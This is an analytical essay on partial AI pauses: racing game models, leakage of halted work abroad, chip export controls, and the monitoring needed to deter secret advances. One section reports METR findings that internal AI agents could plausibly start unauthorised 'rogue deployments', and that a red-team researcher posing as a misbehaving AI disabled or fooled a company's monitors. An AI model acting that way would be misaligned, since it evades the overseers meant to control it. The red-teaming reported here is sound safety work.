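The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth that both firms get from racing together instead of keeping pace with safety. The upper cutoff is the extra growth one firm gets from racing when its rival's path is fixed. If the hazard exceeds the upper cutoff, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. In an example with an effective hazard of 0.9, a leader facing a rival that always races gets 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit if it races too, and 0.3396 if it slows down until the rival catches up. The leader therefore races, though both firms would be better off if both kept pace with safety.

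In the pacing equilibrium, the firm that is behind still races until it draws level. This does no harm because only the most capable system creates danger, so a leader that stops at the threshold removes all of the danger by itself (a coverage of 1) until the follower catches up. When the firms are level, whichever moves ahead creates the danger, and both hold back. In Gan's model, the follower is dangerous while it is still behind, so the leader's restraint achieves less.

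Even when the hazard is high, the leader keeps racing under the pacing strategy if capabilities are already far above the safety threshold, because waiting for safety to catch up takes too long and is itself dangerous. Faster safety progress and more patient firms both make pacing easier to sustain. The firms count only their own lost profits, and they would pace over a wider range of conditions if they also cared about the harm to everyone else.

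### When rivals race however large the catastrophe

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion about the size of the disaster. Two countries are able to deploy artificial general intelligence, and whoever does so first pays I. With probability π the system is safe and yields a prize V, of which the other country gets a share S. With probability 1 − π there is a catastrophe that costs each country D. The leader's expected payoff is

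(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the follower's is

SπV − (1 − π)D.

The catastrophe term is the same whether a country leads or follows, so it cancels when the country compares the two. Each country prefers to lead when V is greater than I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is.

Suppose the winner takes everything, the system is 80 percent likely to be safe, and deployment costs 8. Each country then wants to deploy first if the prize is above 10. If a catastrophe would cost each of them 100, deployment has a positive expected payoff only if the prize is above 35. For a prize between 10 and 35, both countries rush to deploy even though they expect to lose by it. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". Raising the cost of the catastrophe to 1,000 extends the range to 260 but doesn't slow either country down.

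The corrected cost–loss rule gives the same answer. If a country holds back while its rival deploys an equally risky system, its pause has an effectiveness of zero and averts no expected loss, however large the catastrophe would be. If the country believes that its own system is safer, its pause has a negative effectiveness, and a larger potential catastrophe gives it a stronger reason to deploy first. For example, with a 20 percent risk from its own system and a 30 percent risk from the rival's, holding back raises the risk by half, so e is −0.5.

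Tan concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave these payoffs unchanged. Tan prefers financial penalties for unsafe deployment or an agreement to share the prize. In the example with a catastrophe cost of 100, guaranteeing the loser about 42 percent of the prize would stop either country from deploying before deployment was jointly worthwhile. An equal split would remove the incentive to go first.

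### What decides between the two models

The conclusions differ mainly because the papers make different assumptions about what happens when one side waits. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a leader that stops makes the world safer for as long as it stays ahead. In Tan's model, the rival is ready to deploy immediately, so stopping changes only who causes the catastrophe. Tan accepts that a country with reliable evidence that its rival is far from ready could ignore the threat and weigh the danger normally. The preemption argument is therefore strongest at the end of a close race and applies much less to a leader with a one-year lead.

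Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, get both results from a single model of two countries. They assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and allow the cost of catastrophe to exceed the value of winning. When the countries are nearly level and fear losing more than catastrophe, both race. When the perceived cost of catastrophe is high enough, both pause out of self-interest. Between these extremes, each may be willing to pause only if the other does, or a confident leader may pause while the laggard races for a small chance of overtaking it. The last case is a partial pause that the laggard exploits. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence, but the model does not imply that a pause is always in a country's interest.

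The unbound developers' response to a pause can matter more than its coverage. If the risk without a pause is 75 percent, a half-coverage pause averts all 75 percentage points if the unbound developers stop as well, but only 25 if they carry on. If their hazard triples because they are now competing for the lead, the pause raises the risk by 12.5 percentage points.

Rivals respond to the danger they perceive, and both Fudenberg and Koh's model and Tan's assume that the two sides agree on how large it is. Real developers disagree, and those who refuse to join a pause are likely to be the ones who think the danger is small. Suppose the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 and the true effective hazard is 1.2. Two firms that both believed this figure would not race, but a firm that put the hazard at 0.3 would still want to. Evidence that persuaded such a firm of the danger would therefore make a partial pause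 more effective, even if its terms stayed the same.

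## Work that moves to other jurisdictions

A company can obey a pause in the country that imposes it and restart the halted work in a country that does not, perhaps through a foreign subsidiary. Its researchers might also leave and join a new company abroad. Relocation brings back danger that the coverage figure counts as stopped, which makes it a different problem from rivals who never joined the pause, whose danger was never included in that figure.

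### The leakage formula

Set the total danger without a pause at 1. The bound developers account for a share s, so a pause that stopped all their work would leave 1 − s. Suppose that a share ℓ of the halted work, the leakage, restarts out of reach, and that this work is k times as dangerous as the work it replaces. It adds sℓk, which leaves a total danger of

1 − s + sℓk.

The effectiveness of the pause is therefore

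e = s(1 − ℓk).

With a coverage of 0.8, a leakage of 0.25 and a k of 1.5, e is 0.8 × (1 − 0.375) = 0.5. At the usual cost–loss ratio of 0.02, the action threshold is 4 percent, compared with 2.5 percent if nothing leaked. If leakage rises to 0.7, ℓk is 1.05 and e is −0.04, so no probability of catastrophe justifies the pause. The table gives e for other values, all with a coverage of 0.8:

| Leakage (ℓ) | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 1.5 | k = 2 |
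|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.52 | 0.24 | −0.04 | −0.32 |

Coverage affects the size of e but not its sign. The pause does harm whenever ℓk is above 1, and wider coverage then increases the harm because more work moves. This is one way that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good, as Bostrom warns. But if relocated work is no more dangerous than the work it replaces, relocation alone cannot make a pause harmful, because k is then at most 1 and ℓ cannot exceed 1.

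As with partial coverage, adding up shares of danger gives the exact cumulative hazard, but when the probability of catastrophe is high, it overstates how much a pause lowers that probability.

### Predicted and measured leakage in climate policy

The idea of leakage comes from climate economics. When one country makes its factories pay for carbon emissions, some production may move to countries that don't. *Carbon leakage prospects under Phase III of the EU ETS and beyond*, a report on the European Union's carbon market, distinguishes two ratios. Output leakage is the rise in production in less strictly regulated regions divided by the fall in production in the regulated one. Carbon leakage is the same ratio for emissions. Output leakage corresponds to ℓ, and carbon leakage corresponds to ℓk because it also reflects how dirty the relocated production is.

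Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, reviewed research on schemes that cap emissions and let companies trade permits. In 25 modelling studies, predicted carbon leakage ranged from −8 to 90 percent, with a mean of 27 percent. (A negative rate means emissions also fall outside the scheme, for instance because cleaner technology spreads.) With a coverage of 0.8, the mean leakage rate would give a pause an effectiveness of 0.58. The highest rate would give an effectiveness of 0.08 and a threshold of 25 percent. Chen and colleagues caution against applying their mean even to other carbon markets, so it is certainly not an estimate for AI.

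Studies done after these schemes began have found less evidence of leakage. On average, the schemes had no statistically significant effect on international trade or on companies shifting emissions between their own subsidiaries. Investment did move, although in China's pilot schemes researchers found this only about three years after the start, at an average carbon price of $5 a tonne. These studies measure changes in trade or investment, not leakage rates, so their results are not directly comparable with the predicted 27 percent. Eskander and Fankhauser (2021) studied climate legislation more broadly and found no evidence that two decades of it had increased international leakage. In high-income countries, the long-run rate may even be negative.

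This record is less reassuring for a pause than it looks. *Carbon Leakage, Consumption, and Trade*, another review, also reports no evidence of leakage, but attributes this partly to governments having shielded key industries. In the European scheme, the factories most likely to leave received generous free permits. A government could not give the AI companies most likely to leave free permits to continue, because that would defeat the purpose of the pause. It is somewhat reassuring that stricter targets did not significantly raise leakage rates in the models that Chen and colleagues reviewed, but even a strict emissions target is much less restrictive than a ban on production.

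The clearest evidence of production moving comes from American electricity. When a group of north-eastern states capped emissions from power plants, utilities there bought more power from gas plants in neighbouring states. In one model of California's scheme, leakage is 45 percent. Electricity production can shift this easily because the power lines already exist. AI work is more like electricity than steel in this respect, since a researcher in one country can train a model on chips in another.

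Wider coverage leaves fewer developers outside the pause and also reduces leakage. In the models, each additional 10 percentage points of global emissions under a scheme lowers the leakage rate by nearly 5 points. If AI followed the same pattern, raising a pause's coverage from 0.6 to 0.8 would lower ℓk from 0.47 to 0.375 and raise the pause's effectiveness from 0.32 to 0.5. Lower leakage would account for about two-fifths of that gain. Leakage also depends on who joins. In one of the models, leakage through lost competitiveness would drop from 28 to 3 percent if China joined the European Union's effort.

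Governments can also reduce the reward for moving. Measures such as a charge on the carbon in imports lower predicted leakage by about 9 percentage points. The AI equivalent might be to bar models developed in breach of a pause from the home market. If that lowered ℓk from 0.375 to 0.285, e would rise from 0.5 to 0.57. The measure would do little to deter a company that used its new model only to speed up its own research.

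### How dangerous relocated work would be

Relocated carbon emissions can come from cleaner or dirtier production. The gas plants that replaced coal power in the north-eastern states were relatively clean. But rules that exempt small firms can push production towards smaller, more polluting ones.

For AI, k could be above 1 if the new location had weaker safety rules or poorer security against theft, or if the safety staff stayed behind. The people who moved might also be unusually incautious, because they would tend to think the danger is small, like developers who refuse to join a pause. The work that leaks would then be more dangerous on average than the work that stopped, even if every country had the same rules.

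Several things could push k below 1. A team that has just moved may have lost colleagues and tools, and may be years from matching its old models. The new country may also be stricter than people expect. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports a warning from OpenAI that developers will move to countries with little supervision, but disputes this kind of argument and calls the "wild west" of Chinese AI development largely a myth. If that is right, work that moved to China would not automatically become more dangerous, though the two governments might still disagree about what counts as safe.

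At a leakage of 0.25, relocated work would have to be four times as dangerous as the original to cancel the pause. That could happen, because AI danger may not add up the way carbon emissions do. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, but an AI catastrophe may depend on whether anyone builds a sufficiently capable system. One well-funded project that took a tenth of the halted work and reached that level could bring back most of the danger. If its work were eight times as dangerous per unit as the original, ℓk would be 0.8 and e only 0.16. Half of the halted work, scattered among dozens of small laboratories, might bring back almost none of the danger.

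Estimates of ℓ and k should also avoid counting the same effect twice. If a chip shortage means only a tenth of the work restarts, ℓ already reflects the shortage, so k should not fall because of it.

### What limits relocation

The main obstacle to moving work abroad is probably access to chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites figures from the research group Epoch AI showing that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI computing capacity in 2025 and China about 15 percent. If an American pause halted work that used all of the American capacity, data centres elsewhere could take on at most a third of it, and only by stopping all their existing work. If the halted work used half of the American capacity, the limit would be two-thirds, which is the leakage at which a pause with k = 1.5 stops doing any good.

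Both limits assume that the relocated work cannot use the American chips. A pause would free a great many chips, and their owners would want to rent them out. If a developer could move its legal address abroad and keep using the same machines, the location of the chips would not limit its work. A pause therefore needs rules about what the freed chips may be used for, as well as about who must stop.

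Moving to Chinese chips would greatly reduce the computing power available. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that the chips operating at Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia were equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90 percent interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger is one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has only about 7 percent of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026. On Epoch AI's figures, all of these chips together would have about 60 percent of Colossus 2's computing power.

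Suppose a project that filled Colossus 2 moved to Horinger and took over the entire site. If progress is proportional to computing power, leakage ℓ is 0.07, and with s = 0.8 and k = 1.5 the pause's effectiveness e is 0.72. If progress grows only with the square root of computing power, the smaller site slows the project less, so ℓ rises to 0.27 and e falls to 0.48. Even a good count of chips therefore leaves leakage uncertain, because leakage also depends on how progress scales with computing power.

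The gap in chips is unlikely to close soon. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia, largely because export controls limit what it can manufacture. Electricity is less of an obstacle in China, which Cottier and Bye describe as having abundant energy. Other countries might have spare chips but no quick way to power them.

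Skilled staff now tend to move to the United States. Dan Wang writes in *America and China* (Freedom Frequency, November 2026) that American companies attract researchers from China with higher salaries, more computing power and talented colleagues. An American pause on capability work would weaken all three attractions for the people who do that work, so the current concentration of talent in the United States is poor evidence that the talent would stay during a pause.

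A relocated team would also need a model to start from. If it could not take its old one, it might have to rebuild, perhaps by distillation (training a model on answers from a more capable one). Existing models stay in use during a pause, so the team could still distill them unless companies guarded against it. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing an unnamed source, that such safeguards are partly why the Chinese company Z.AI has fallen behind schedule with its next flagship model. Distillation could help a relocated team catch up with the paused frontier, but there would be no newer American models to learn from after that.

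All these obstacles shrink with time, because companies can build data centres and hire people. Suppose leakage is 0.1 in the first year of a pause, 0.25 in the second and 0.5 in the third, with s = 0.8 and k = 1.5 throughout. Effectiveness falls from 0.68 to 0.5 and then to 0.2. If each year costs 2 units and carries a separate danger with a loss of 100, the threshold for that year rises from 2.9 to 4 and then 10 percent. A government could therefore be right to begin the pause but wrong to renew it for a third year without first reducing leakage. Some relocated work might also stay abroad after the pause ended, which would reduce the coverage of any later pause.

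### What controls on remote chip access show

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still remotely use such chips located in other countries. BIS (2026), the US Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, describes a new rule as a way to stop companies from getting around the restrictions through data centres in third countries. The rule took effect on November 19, 2026.

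Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is roughly 760 H100 chips, or about one percent of Horinger. The rule adds up the computing power of linked data centres, so splitting work between them does not avoid the threshold. It also covers chips whose owners change their use after export. Data centres that already provided such services have 90 days to obtain a licence.

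Moonshot, a leading Chinese AI company, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power, according to unnamed people cited by The Business Times as familiar with the matter. The rule may not cut off all access, since it allows for licences and has a threshold. If it did, and the expectation is right, the loss would at least halve the company's pace of major releases but would not stop its work.

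For a pause, the most useful feature of these controls is that they apply to a company wherever it operates. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes guidance from May 2026 confirming that an earlier licence requirement covers subsidiaries of Chinese companies in any country. A pause designed the same way would bind an American developer's laboratory in London or Singapore, but not researchers who resigned and founded an unrelated company there.

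A gap in the controls can also last longer than most proposed pauses. Four years passed between the first restrictions on chips and the rule on remote access. Other gaps may remain. *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House official alleged Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips to build its Kimi K3 model, though Nvidia's chief executive disagrees. The November rule also formally removed an export-control category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The category came from a 2025 rule that the government had announced it would not enforce. Controls on chips alone would not stop a developer from sending its existing model abroad and continuing to develop it there.

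But export controls are a different policy from a pause. They slow foreign developers who were never bound by domestic rules, while relocation involves domestic developers trying to escape those rules. The November rule requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but it exempts qualifying users with American headquarters, which are the companies an American pause would need to keep from moving. Moonshot's experience is therefore some evidence of how much computing power matters, but very little evidence of what share of an American company's work would restart elsewhere.

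### The pause on gain-of-function research

Who a pause covers depends heavily on which connection to a government, such as receiving its funding, brings someone under its rules. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for certain gain-of-function studies that could be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or better at spreading through the air between mammals. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for research that might create dangerous new pathogens.

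The pause applied only to work that depended on federal money, though the government asked other researchers to stop voluntarily. A foreign laboratory with an American grant could therefore lose its funding, while a privately funded laboratory in the United States could carry on. This design may have been reasonable for a field that relied heavily on public grants. But private companies pay for most frontier AI development, so a pause limited to federal funding would have coverage close to zero, and developers would have no need to move.

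Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health, said when the pause ended that it had initially halted 21 projects, and that the agency had later let ten of them continue as exceptions. Those exceptions differ from leakage because the agency chose which projects could continue and could favour the safer or more useful ones, whereas developers who leave to escape a pause make that choice themselves.

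There seems to be no estimate of how much of the halted research restarted with private money or in other countries. Laboratories that can safely handle such viruses are expensive and scarce, which probably made moving difficult. But ℓ cannot be estimated from the virus pause. To estimate it for an AI pause, a government would have to start recording, before the pause began, where researchers, chips and projects were.

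## Undisclosed work inside a paused developer

A developer can also continue the halted work in secret without moving. Outsiders judge an AI company mainly by the models it sells, which are usually not its best. A company could therefore break a pause for months before anyone outside noticed. If the pause stopped only releases, the company could do the same work legally.

### The gap between internal and released models

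AI companies use their most capable models internally first, often for months before public release. These unreleased models help build the next generation, according to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* in the newsletter secureainow.

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have made such a deployment hard to shut down, but METR expected rogue deployments to become much more robust within months.

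The capability gap may have been small at that time. According to URIBurner's machine-generated summary, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, none of the four companies' models was significantly more capable than the best models publicly documented by 19 May. That comparison gives the public models two extra months to catch up, so they could still have lagged by about two months.

By November the gap seems to have grown. More than two dozen unnamed sources told Mills (2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*) that unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI were far more powerful than the released ones, and that many employees doubted the companies could release them safely. Worried employees may be more willing than others to talk to a reporter, but some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version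 of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

People at both companies are now debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. If the companies do this, their released models will reveal even less about their progress.

### Why a pause on releases leaves much of the danger

A pause on releases would stop companies from selling new models but let them keep training models and using them internally. Bostrom assumes that a catastrophe could happen only at launch, in which case the pause would remove all the danger while it lasted. Some danger would remain if training and internal use are also dangerous, as Gan assumes.

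If a fifth of the danger comes from public use and the rest from training and internal use, a pause on releases has an effectiveness of at most 0.2, and the action threshold is at least 10 percent instead of 2 percent. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." If the main danger is AI that speeds up its own development, most of that development happens before release.

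Internal safeguards reduce this danger by an uncertain amount. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) describes a test in which a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic and acted as a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's existing monitors with modest effort. However, monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately, and METR thought the models of the time would have found it very hard to defeat the monitors as the researcher did.

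A pause on releases could speed up research. In Gan's baseline, a developer at full speed gives half of its computing power to capability research and 45 percent to customers. If it had nothing new to sell and moved 15 percentage points from customers to research, its research would go about 14 percent faster. Lost revenue might eventually outweigh this gain. Rivals and governments would also lose the evidence that new releases give them, which helps companies trust each other's restraint.

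### How a lag in disclosure undermines restraint

In the main version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm sees its rival's progress at once. In an extension, a new model stays hidden inside the firm for a fixed time before the firm deploys it. Suppose both firms are keeping pace with the safety threshold, which rises at a speed g below 1, and one secretly starts racing at speed 1:

1. During the lag, the rival sees only models that fit the agreed pace, so it does not react. The secret racer gains 1 − g units of capability on it for every unit of time.
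2. When the lag ends, the first of the faster models comes out and the rival starts racing too. By then the secret racer leads by the length of the lag multiplied by 1 − g.
3. Both firms now race at top speed, so the rival never closes the gap. The secret racer keeps earning more than it would in an even race until a disaster ends both firms' profits.

Restraint depends on the threat that cheating will start a race. A longer lag weakens the threat because the cheat enters that race with a larger lead. If β = 1 and g = 0.5, a lag of one unit of time eventually makes the cheat's profits 65 percent higher than in an even race.

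The lag matters only when the hazard is between the two cutoffs of the main model. If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, firms cannot sustain a safe pace even with a very short lag. Above the upper cutoff they can do so at any lag, because the extra danger outweighs the extra profit even if the rival never reacts. With a constant hazard, a discount rate of 3, and the parameters that put the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1, their formula gives these limits:

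| Hazard | Longest lag at which a safe pace can last |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any |

For scale, a firm that races while its rival stands still doubles its profit every 0.35 units of time. When the hazard rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the firms can tolerate a lag seven times as long. Even where the firms can sustain a safe pace, it is still an equilibrium for both to race.

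The extension treats hidden models as harmless until the firm deploys them. If they are dangerous before deployment, a secret race does more damage than it does in the extension, though the added danger gives the firm another reason not to start one.

### How much outsiders can see

Fudenberg and Koh suggest firms could shorten the lag by committing to reveal internal progress, perhaps to an evaluator such as METR. The evaluations so far fall well short of such a commitment. The four companies joined the spring exercise voluntarily, and each could have withdrawn silently before approving any of its non-public information for the report. They could also redact that information, and METR noted a redaction only if it considered the redacted material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

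The evaluators had more access in the autumn but could publish little of what they learned. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. This concern is legitimate, since such information could help rivals catch up sooner. A company could address part of it by disclosing what its internal models can do but not how it built them.

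Public statements can also sound surer than private ones. In its public August report, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version called a factor above 2 plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. During a pause, a regulator would need to learn of such a disagreement in time to act on it.

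California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to report to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, summarizing their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must also publish a safety framework that covers internal use and report critical safety incidents. But the law doesn't require them to announce each new internal model or training run, so a regulator could receive every required summary and still not know that a company had resumed capability work.

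Federal bills have started to address this gap. After METR's spring report, secureainow complained that virtually every AI bill in Congress focused on checks before public release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, but by early December Congress had passed none of the major proposals, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet*. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that developers share evidence about internal incidents, about whether their agents could do serious harm unnoticed, and about how much AI is speeding up their research.

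### What it takes to deter a secret advance

*Agreements Have a Clock* includes a game that shows how much monitoring an agreement needs. Two countries agree to pause, and each can comply or secretly advance. Gan assumes these payoffs for a country, before the cost of monitoring:

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Country pauses** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **Country advances** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

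The payoffs come from assumed values. Survival is worth 1 to each country and strategic control another 4, which the two share equally unless one breaks out alone. The probability of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each country's payoff is therefore 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. Gan acknowledges that the values for survival and control are not based on evidence.

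Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1.0. Monitoring changes this if it uncovers a secret advance soon enough. Let m be the average number of findings a month when somebody is cheating, and w the response window in months. The probability of a finding in time is

1 − exp(−mw).

After a timely finding the other country restarts its own programme, and both get the race payoff of 1.0. Otherwise the cheat gets 3.2. A country therefore complies if

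2.5 ≥ (1 − exp(−mw)) × 1.0 + exp(−mw) × 3.2.

This is true when exp(−mw) is at most 1.5/2.2, or 0.68, so mw must be at least 0.383. If M is the payoff from mutual restraint, B from a successful breakout and R from a race, the general deterrence condition is

m ≥ ln[(B − R)/(M − R)]/w.

A 32 percent chance of timely detection is thus enough to deter cheating. The window is 12 months at the start of the pause, so m must be at least 0.0319, or one finding every 31 months on average.

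The countries must also be willing to pay for the monitoring. It costs each of them 27m, and each gains 1.5 from restraint compared with a race, so m can be at most 1.5/27 = 0.0556. Deterrence requires m to be at least 0.0319, so an agreement is possible. It is not guaranteed, because mutual racing is still an equilibrium.

Deterrence at this level offers little protection against a government that cheats anyway, perhaps because it misjudges the odds or values a breakout more than is assumed in the game. Its secret advance would succeed 68 percent of the time. Cutting that to 10 percent would take about 0.19 findings a month and cost each country 5.2, more than three times its gain from restraint. The most monitoring both countries would pay for still leaves a 51 percent chance of success.

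A government supervising its own companies has an advantage over a rival country because it can punish a company that cheats without restarting the race. If a company with these payoffs expected a payoff of 0 after being caught, instead of 1.0, a 22 percent chance of detection would deter it. Independent sources of information also help because their rates of findings add together. If inspectors produced 0.03 findings a month and whistleblowers 0.02, the chance of a finding within 12 months would be 45 percent.

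### Why the response window shrinks

In Gan's main example, the response window is the time a secret programme in the follower country needs to catch up with the leader's frozen frontier. The gap in capability stays the same while both countries comply, but computing power keeps growing. A secret programme that starts later has more of it and catches up sooner:

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Payoff from restraint after monitoring costs |
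|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The two conditions can both hold only while the window is at least 6.89 months (0.383/0.0556). The window falls below that length at month 18.9. At month 24, enough monitoring would still deter cheating, but its cost would leave each country with less than the 1.0 it would get from racing.

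Changing one assumption at a time moves the last month in which the agreement can hold:

| Change | Last month |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |

With cheaper monitoring, the game stops applying after month 31.8, because the planned 36-month pause would end before a secret programme could catch up.

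If inspectors verify that the follower does as much safety research as the leader, the pause becomes safer and the agreement can hold under more conditions, even with the same response window. Gan illustrates this by lowering the probability of catastrophe under mutual restraint from 10 to 6.8 percent. The payoff from restraint rises to 2.6, so cheating is less tempting and both countries will pay more for monitoring. A response window of 5.44 months is then enough to sustain the agreement.

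The agreement can hold for less time when the countries are closer in capability. If they are equal and a breakout becomes decisive after 12 months' worth of full-speed progress, the agreement can hold until month 12.4. If six months' worth is decisive, the agreement cannot start at the baseline monitoring cost. The AI Futures Project's proposed five-year pause is much longer than any of these periods, so it would need cheaper monitoring or other terms that keep restraint worthwhile.

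The figure of month 18.9 depends on the game's assumption that a race carries a 40 percent risk, so it is not a forecast. Gan's simulation puts that risk at 80 percent. At 80 percent, a leader that discovered cheating would at first rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart would not be credible. The threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, once safety research has made a race less deadly, and the agreement can then hold only until month 10.4.

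The result also assumes that a temporary lead is valuable in itself. In the simulation, a follower that starts cheating at the beginning of the pause overtakes the frozen leader, but the leader still reaches top-expert AI first after its scheduled restart. If all that mattered were reaching top-expert AI first, the follower's breakout would not be decisive.

### Concealment under the Biological Weapons Convention

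A government can hide a forbidden programme for much longer than these response windows. The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no routine inspections. The Soviet Union joined it but secretly expanded its weapons programme, largely through Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise.

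In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a violation of the Biological Weapons Convention, but Western governments did not get a detailed inside account of the Soviet biological weapons programme until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

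One case cannot establish a detection rate, but one decisive finding in 14 years would imply a rate of about 0.006 a month. With a 12-month response window, the chance of timely detection would be 7 percent, compared with 32 percent in Gan's game. Faster detection might not have been enough, because the United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969 and a threat to restart its own programme would have had little credibility.

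Frontier AI should be easier to monitor in one respect, because training needs large data centres that are visible to satellites. But a pause lets those data centres keep serving customers and doing safety research, so a forbidden training run could look much like permitted work from outside. Biopreparat had similar cover, because much of the equipment for making medicines can also make weapons. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* therefore proposes placing inspectors inside laboratories and data centres, where they could question staff and examine the hardware, and argues that secret training runs would then be extremely difficult.

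### Effectiveness when restraint depends on deterrence

Concealment makes a pause's effectiveness nearly all-or-nothing. In Gan's simulation, a 36-month pause that both countries obey lowers the risk of catastrophe from 80 to 2.3 percent, an effectiveness of 0.97. If the agreement collapses into a race early, the effectiveness is near zero. A later collapse would preserve some of the benefit, because the countries would keep what they had learned about safety.

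Suppose effectiveness is 0.97 if deterrence holds and 0.1 if it fails. With a 70 percent chance that it holds, average effectiveness is 0.71 and the action threshold is 2.8 percent. With a 30 percent chance, average effectiveness falls to 0.36 and the threshold rises to 5.5 percent.

Small improvements in monitoring can therefore have very different effects. At the start of the pause in Gan's game, raising m from 0.025 to 0.030 increases the chance of timely detection from 26 to 30 percent, but there is still an incentive to cheat. Raising m to 0.032 removes that incentive.

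Monitoring that is too weak to deter secret work can increase the danger. Under the game's assumptions, a secret advance carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe if it goes unanswered, but 40 percent if the other country discovers it and responds by racing. Stopping the secret programme without restarting the other one would avoid this problem, and a government can do that more easily to a domestic company than to a foreign power.

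Months without a known violation are also less reassuring here than under the all-or-nothing pause described earlier, where each one made it more likely that the pause worked. This is because the temptation to cheat grows with computing power, and a secret programme may already be under way. After 18 months without a known violation, a government that had not strengthened its monitoring would have little reason to expect the next six to be as safe.

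## Choosing among pause proposals that each protect only partly

A government worried about AI can slow development, pause alone, or try to get rival countries to pause too. Each option averts a different share of the loss at a different cost. Much of the 2026 debate about the speed of AI is about which option to choose.

### Comparing each measure with the next best one

A measure that costs C and has an effectiveness of e leaves an expected expense of C + p(1 − e)L. If C₁ and e₁ describe a weaker measure and C₂ and e₂ a stronger one, the stronger measure has the lower expected expense when

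p > (C₂ − C₁)/((e₂ − e₁)L).

A decision-maker should therefore move to a stronger measure when the probability of catastrophe exceeds the extra cost divided by the extra protection. If the weaker option is doing nothing, which has zero cost and zero effectiveness, this rule reduces to the corrected rule for a single action.

The following ladder uses L = 100 and invented figures:

| Measure | Cost (C) | Effectiveness (e) | Threshold compared with doing nothing | Threshold compared with slowdown |
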